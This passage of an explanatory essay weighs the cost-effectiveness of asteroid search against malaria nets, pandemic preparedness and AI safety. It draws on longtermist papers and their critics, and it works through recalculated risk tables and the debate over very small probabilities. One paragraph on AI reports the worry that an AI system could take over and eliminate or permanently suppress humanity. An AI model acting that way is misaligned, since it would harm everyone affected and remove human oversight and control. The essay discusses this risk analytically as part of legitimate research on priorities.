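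Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as before, and the population never catches up with what it would have been without the disaster. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the population recovers. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. With Alexandrie and Eden's numbers, a disaster that kills more than 13% of people eventually shrinks the population by an even larger share.

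If a disaster also destroys buildings, machines and natural resources in the same proportion as people, the survivors are no richer than before, and none of these models predicts a recovery. Alexandrie's forum summary of the chapter gives an asteroid impact as an example. The example isn't ideal, because most of the expected deaths come from an impact winter, which would starve people but leave most buildings standing.

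If a catastrophic impact left the population a quarter smaller for the whole Earthbound future, D in Newberry's estimate would be 2.5 × 10^13 lives instead of 1.9 billion. Recalculating with this figure gives a cost of $600 million / (1/5,000 × 2.5 × 10^13 × 1/20) = $2.40 per life, 1/7,500 of the $18,000 for existential impacts. Asteroids of 1–10 km would then be the main reason to search, even for someone who cares mostly about the far future.

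One reply is that resources may limit the population again, because evolution favours people who want more children or because machine labour keeps growing until it runs short of energy or land. Humanity would then recover from anything short of extinction. Such futures could also contain most of the lives at stake, so they could account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely. This reply is convincing for the Solar System scenario, where people multiply until they use all the Sun's energy, but less so for the Earthbound one, where the population is assumed to stay at 11 billion. Alexandrie and Eden add that if resources are the limit, permanently increasing them could do as much good as preventing extinction.

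### Lives that never begin

All these totals count preventing a future person's existence as equivalent to a death. That follows from the total view in population ethics, which holds that the world is better the more good lives it contains. Defenders of neutrality reject this view because they think that making people happy is good, but that creating more happy people has little or no value in itself. Thorstad names Jan Narveson and Johann Frick as philosophers who hold this position. Alexandrie and Eden also cite David Benatar and Richard Pettigrew, who question the more basic assumption that human extinction would be bad.

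Extinction would still be harmful under neutrality because, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out, it would kill all 7.6 billion people then alive. Even a small reduction in the risk could therefore be good value. But this adds very little to the value of detecting asteroids, because objects of 10 km or more hit so rarely. A recalculation that counts only 1.9 billion immediate deaths puts the existential cost at about $9.5 million per life. Someone who accepts neutrality would therefore judge the past search almost entirely by the catastrophic estimate, however large the human future might be.

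## Comparison with malaria nets, pandemics and AI safety

In June 2021, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used Newberry's inputs in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin roughly 100 years from now. To argue for it, they look for a way to spend money that does many times more good in the far future than the most that money can reliably do in the near future. A single example would be enough to make their case, at least for a government or donor free to spend on any cause.

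Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria, as their standard for near-future benefits. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They accept that some more speculative project might do better, and they leave out any effects that nets have on the far future.

Asteroid detection is the best-quantified longtermist example in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and MacAskill. They calculate its value under three estimates of the number of future lives. The main estimate, 10^24, is the lowest they consider reasonable. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario and no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is Newberry's Earthbound scenario. The bookseller Abbey's lists the paper as the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University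 Press, 2025), but the figures here come from the 2021 working paper.

### Extinction risk removed per $100

The simplest way to compare the options is by how much extinction risk each removes per $100. In *Summary*, Thornley estimates that spending $1.2 billion on further asteroid search would reduce the risk by 1 in 300 billion, or about 2.8 × 10^-19 per $100. Malaria nets save 0.025 lives per $100, so further search matches them if the future holds about 9 × 10^16 lives (0.025 / (2.8 × 10^-19)).

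The last column of the table is a recalculation, as are the per-$100 risk figures for everything except Spaceguard.

| Option | Total effect and cost | Risk removed per $100 | Lives saved per $100 if the future holds 10^14 | Future lives needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard, to 2012 | 1 in 3 billion for $71 million | 5 × 10^-16 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Further asteroid search | 1 in 300 billion for $1.2 billion | 3 × 10^-19 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
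| Pandemic preparedness | 1 in 2.2 million for $250 billion | 2 × 10^-16 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI safety | 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion | 10^-12 | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

Every option is more cost-effective than malaria nets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, Spaceguard is about twice as cost-effective as nets if it cost $71 million. If it cost $600 million, as Newberry assumes, $100 reduces risk by 5.6 × 10^-17 and saves 0.0056 lives, less than a quarter of what the same amount spent on nets would save.

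Even at the lower cost, the original Spaceguard does only about twice as well as nets, which falls short of the "many times greater" benefit that Greaves and MacAskill need. Donors today can no longer fund that survey, only further search, which costs 17 times as much and addresses a risk 100 times smaller, so it removes about 1,700 times less risk per dollar. On the restricted estimate, further search does about 900 times worse than nets. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument holds even on that estimate, but among these examples only AI safety outperforms nets on it by a large margin.

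The pandemic figure is very uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century, with results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest results, which they consider flawed, and average the other two to get 1 in 22,000. They then assume that $250 billion spent on healthcare systems removes 1% of the risk. Across the full range of estimates, the risk removed per $100 would be between 7 × 10^-18 and 8 × 10^-14. Even the lowest of these is 24 times better than further asteroid search. The assumed programme also isn't targeted at the worst pandemics, since it strengthens healthcare in general.

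The comparison with nets is less certain. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, assuming that background risk stays at 1% per century and that the spending reduces pandemic risk only this century. The two methods Greaves and MacAskill use then give costs of $1,800 to $150,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

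Background risk has no such effect on the ranking of extinction risks against each other. If options A and B each prevent the loss of the same N future lives,

(risk removed by A × N) / (risk removed by B × N) = risk removed by A / risk removed by B

The number of future lives, N, affects the choice between asteroid search and malaria nets, but it cancels out when asteroid search is compared with work on pandemics. On these figures, further asteroid search is therefore the lowest priority for someone who wants to prevent extinction, whether N is 10^10 or 10^24.

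The cancellation is less exact for AI, because an AI catastrophe might not cause extinction. Greaves and MacAskill worry that an AI system could take over and eliminate or permanently suppress humanity, and that a dictator could use AI to make a regime last indefinitely. A very large population could live on under either kind of rule, and preventing that would make lives better rather than add more of them. This matters to people who hold the neutral view of creating lives, because they consider a future full of miserable people a great loss even though they don't think the same of a future without people.

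### Where the AI figure comes from

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they rely on expert judgement. In a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from human-level AI was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill take 1–10% as the usual range but assume only 0.1%, to be cautious. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk, which gives the 1 in 100,000 in the table.

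The 0.1% comes from surveys, although the researchers were giving opinions about something that has never happened. The 1% is an assumption. Both AI inputs are therefore judgements, whereas the chance of a large impact is estimated from crater records and counts of asteroids. The finding that AI safety is 3.6 million times as cost-effective as further asteroid search thus compares an assumed number with a partly measured one.

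More recent sources help in estimating the size of the risk, but much less in estimating how far spending would reduce it. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, discusses a model by the economist Charles Jones, who concludes that society should spend a substantial fraction of GDP on reducing existential risk from AI. Chevalier notes that some individual experts put the extinction risk as low as the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact, about 1 in 700,000 a year. That is roughly 1 in 7,000 per century, a seventh of the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill treat as a cautious minimum.

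The next table shows the AI estimate reworked with these figures. The last row uses inputs that Greaves and MacAskill describe as unreasonably pessimistic. The break-even sizes are recalculations.

| Chance of AI catastrophe this century | Share averted by $1 billion | Risk removed per $100 | Future lives needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (survey median) | 1% | 5 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^8 |
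| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1% | 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| 1 in 7,000 (low expert estimate) | 1% | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 0.001% (pessimistic case) | 0.001% | 10^-17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |

In the pessimistic case, AI safety spending saves only 0.001 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, fewer than malaria nets. It still removes 36 times as much risk per dollar as further asteroid search. It would be less cost-effective than asteroid search only if $1 billion reduced the risk by less than 1 in 360 billion, or did more harm than good. The exact factor of 3.6 million therefore means very little, but the ranking is hard to reverse by making the AI inputs smaller.

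At the survey median, AI safety work can be more cost-effective than malaria nets even without counting future generations, because it needs only 5 × 10^8 lives to be at stake and about 8 billion people are alive now. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, the work saves a present life for about $250. With the more cautious 0.1%, the cost is $12,500, three times that of nets but far below what governments pay to save a life.

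In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue on similar grounds that the case for preventing catastrophes can rest on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than longtermism. They argue that a democratic government can defend this analysis more easily, because the longtermist argument would also justify imposing extreme burdens on people alive today. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill estimated that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States. At the rate assumed in his paper with Greaves, reducing the risk by that much would cost $100 billion.

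Chevalier estimates that the United States spent under $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk of a devastating impact, and calculates that the spending makes sense if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Other countries can benefit without paying, and voters find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on such a small risk. Both problems are probably worse for AI, where a country may also make money by ignoring the risk. When Chevalier wrote, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

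The share of risk that $1 billion averts also depends on how much others have already spent. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on AI risk, was spending under $30 million a year on it. At that rate, it would have taken more than three decades to spend $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long term.

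### Thorstad on how far the argument reaches

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that when Congress was deciding in the 1990s whether to fund the Spaceguard search, the expected long-term benefits may have exceeded any short-term good the money could have done. But he considers the case "quite special" because it avoids three problems that affect most decisions.

He calls one of them rapid diminution. The chance that an action has a very large lasting effect usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows, so the largest effects add little to its expected value. Thorstad's evidence comes from economic historians, who have found it surprisingly hard to identify events with lasting consequences. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas didn't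 differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption.

Effects can also *wash out*. An action that might do great good in the far future might also do great harm, and people usually have too little evidence to tell which is more likely. Researchers have tested few forecasts that look even 20 or 30 years ahead, and Thorstad knows of none tested over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields. Finally, people can only choose among options they know about. Perhaps treating one particular group of seventeen children for blindness would change the course of history, but no donor could identify that group.

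Asteroid search avoids these three problems because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead, and Congress had a workable plan to consider. Thorstad thinks all three can affect work on AI and engineered pandemics. Even wealthy donors may struggle to change such large industries, there is much less evidence about these risks than about asteroids, and critics doubt that anyone has found an effective way to reduce them. One of his examples is OpenAI, in which effective altruists invested at least $30 million, hoping to make the industry more careful. They may have helped to fund a company that builds dangerous systems, and they lost their places on its board in 2023.

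The AI estimate counts only the good that the money might do, so the chance of backfiring is a serious objection to it. But the expected harm would have to cancel almost all of the expected good to change the ranking. If AI safety work did good 51% of the time and equal harm 49% of the time, it would keep 2% of its value and still be 72,000 times as cost-effective as further asteroid search. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Thorstad would answer that with so little evidence, nobody should be confident even about whether the effect is good or bad.

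In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) put that question to an online forum, and one commenter replied that strong longtermism needs only one good option. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which work on asteroid threats. If that does more good in the long run than malaria nets do in the short run, strong longtermism is true of every such decision, even if most other options do badly.

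The reply is logically right, and Thorstad's three problems don't answer it. But it works only if further asteroid search is more cost-effective than malaria nets, which requires a future of more than 9 × 10^16 expected lives, and only if private donations add something to what governments already pay for. Thorstad has a better defence in his other work, since a background risk of 0.1% per century leaves an Earthbound humanity with only 10^13 future lives. The reply also does little to support the causes that most longtermists favour. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* makes a related distinction between the limited view that the standard arguments support and a broader one that would apply to many more decisions.

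If the future is very large, the argument would apply to almost every choice. Thorstad imagines someone who buys a cheaper breakfast cereal and donates the savings. On the main estimate of 10^24 future lives, $1 given to further asteroid search saves about 3,000 of them, so even the choice of cereal matters mostly through its effect on extinction risk. On the restricted estimate, the same dollar saves 0.0000003 lives.

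Thorstad's concession about Spaceguard also depends on the number of future lives. His cost per life is $42,000 when it includes the chance of an impact, but this assumes that people avert every impact they detect. With Newberry's figure of 5% instead, the cost is $840,000, about 200 times that of nets. The concession therefore doesn't hold for the 10^13 future lives Thorstad uses, and would require at least 2 × 10^15.

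*Three mistakes* also misreports one of Greaves and MacAskill's results, saying that they put the cost of early asteroid detection at 14 cents per life. Their main estimate is 500 million lives *per $100*, or 5 million lives per dollar, and their restricted estimate is $2,000 per life. Thorstad appears to have divided the whole $71 million by 500 million, which gives 14 cents. The error makes detection look 710,000 times less cost-effective than in their main estimate, but Thorstad's criticisms don't depend on it.

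### Acting on very small chances

Spending $1.2 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 300 billion would almost certainly prevent nothing, while spending the same sum on nets would save about 300,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill consider reliance on such small probabilities one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. In their example, someone can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people would die. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always favours such gambles when the payoff is large enough.

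The case for further asteroid search can depend on a small chance of a very large future as well as a small chance of preventing extinction. Someone who otherwise expects an Earthbound future could reach the 9 × 10^16 expected lives needed to match nets by giving the Solar System scenario a chance of 1 in 11 billion. The chance that the money prevents extinction and that humanity then fills the Solar System would be about 1 in 3 × 10^21.

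Greaves and MacAskill answer that refusing such gambles has strange consequences too. They cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who describe a series of trades that starts with a modest, certain benefit. Each trade makes the benefit slightly less likely but far larger, and the last offers a tiny chance of something enormous. Most people would accept any one of these trades. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject at least one of them, and so has to hold that no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

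Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the chances involved aren't always so small. People wear cycle helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. Spending $1 billion on AI safety is assumed to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times larger. The figure for pandemic preparedness, 1 in 2.2 million, is close to one in a million. They concede that the point is weaker for individuals, since a $10,000 donation might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

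This second answer doesn't help asteroid search. Even for a whole society, a chance of 1 in 300 billion is about 300,000 times smaller than the risks people wear helmets for, and a $10,000 donation would buy a chance of 1 in 36 quadrillion. A donor who ignores very small probabilities would drop asteroid search, the option with the best evidence, and might keep AI safety, whose probability is an assumption. The case for further asteroid search therefore has to rely on the argument that ignoring small chances leads to something worse. Greaves and MacAskill accept that argument only tentatively, because research on alternatives to expected value had barely begun when they wrote.
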